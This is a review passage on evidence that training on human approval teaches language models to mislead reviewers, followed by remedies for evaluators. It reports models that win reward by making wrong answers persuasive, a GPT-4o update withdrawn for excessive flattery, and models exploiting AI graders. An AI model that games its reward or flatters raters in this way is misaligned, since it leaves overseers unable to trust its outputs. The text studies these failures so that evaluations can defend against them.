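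They repeated the training with chatbot users' preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn but can't be the only cause of the original result.

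In a response printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that many training systems cut long texts. They had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to read a long source.

The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code also truncated about a third of the programming problems. The measured acceptance rates still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is unclear whether a model trained with enough information would mislead people as much. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering,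 as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

Later studies find parts of the same pattern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80% and also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can increase without being right more often.

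In the most direct test on newer models, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps a rater tell right answers from wrong ones (*Justified or Just Convincing?*). They followed an open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training on school mathematics problems and looked at wrong answers that a rater would have accepted without an explanation. With the explanation, raters caught 72% of these before the model was trained on preferences and 60% afterwards. The test had only 200 questions, so the drop is based on few wrong answers.

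Across seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate models tended to give the explanations that helped raters least, especially on wrong answers. This may be partly because more accurate models make fewer easy mistakes, although Zhu and colleagues partly allowed for that by separating answers that raters could judge without an explanation from those they couldn't.

The raters in these comparisons were other language models. In a smaller study, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the explanation and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. This difference is too small to show that explanations mislead people, but the study gives no sign that they help.

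The size of the effect is unknown for the strongest models of late 2026, because none of these studies measured how often people accept such a model's wrong answers before and after it is trained on human approval. Still, the evidence suggests that greater accuracy doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch as many as they used to.

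### What an evaluator can do

| Remedy | Effect on accepting shown answers | Effect on persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers answer before seeing the output | Prevents it, if the first answer is the reference | Prevents it, if answers can be compared directly |
| Hiding which answers come from the model | Little in the one direct test | Did not prevent them |
| More time or better tools | Uncertain | Helps if the tools add information |
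| Tests or known answers not used in training | Removes the reviewer's judgement | Exposes the errors that the tests cover |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's advice if they must decide before seeing it. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which such measures made people rely less on AI without making them better at telling when to rely on it. This limitation matters less for an evaluator, who can use the first answer as the reference and ignore any revision. The gap between 0.47 and 0.79 in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Having reviewers answer first works poorly for long proofs or open-ended advice, where a correct answer may look nothing like the reviewer's own. It also doesn't remove errors that people and models make without being influenced by each other's answers.

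Schroeder and colleagues told some annotators that the suggestions came from AI and called them "suggested tags" for others. Both groups adopted most of them. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers accepted more wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, even though they didn't know which model had produced each answer. Hiding the source may even out the effect of people's attitudes to AI, but neither experiment tested that.

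None of these experiments varied the time limit for judging a language model's answers. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. Tools that bring in new information look more promising. When Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an explanation with alternative solutions and point out conflicts, raters got better at judging mathematics answers. Fact-checking by a stronger model helped with factual questions. Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not consistently help.

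Replacing the people with AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of an earlier score in the case tested. AI judges can also reward style. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes how a model trained against an AI grader lost 43% of its gain in reward once its answers were rephrased.

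Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they could measure correctness without relying on rushed reviewers. Each programming problem had an average of 34 tests, of which training had used only two. When they instead trained models using all the tests, or the right answers to the questions, the models were correct more often and misled people far less.

Keeping some tests out of training is essential, because a model can learn to pass the tests it is trained on without solving the problem. The held-out tests also need to be of a different kind from the training tests, because tests, like planted errors, can only reveal the mistakes they were built to detect. The evaluators' own tests were new to the trained model, but they were simple, like the two used in training, and faulty programs often passed them.

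Grading against known answers requires a reliable way to decide whether the model's answer matches. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one language model used to check answers to mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those rates, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would have a measured accuracy of 64%, and the error would grow if the model learned to exploit the checker during training. Where the answer is a number or a program's output, an exact comparison avoids most of these errors. For other tasks, experts without time limits can audit a sample of approved and rejected answers, as with the abstracts, and repeat the audit after each round of training.
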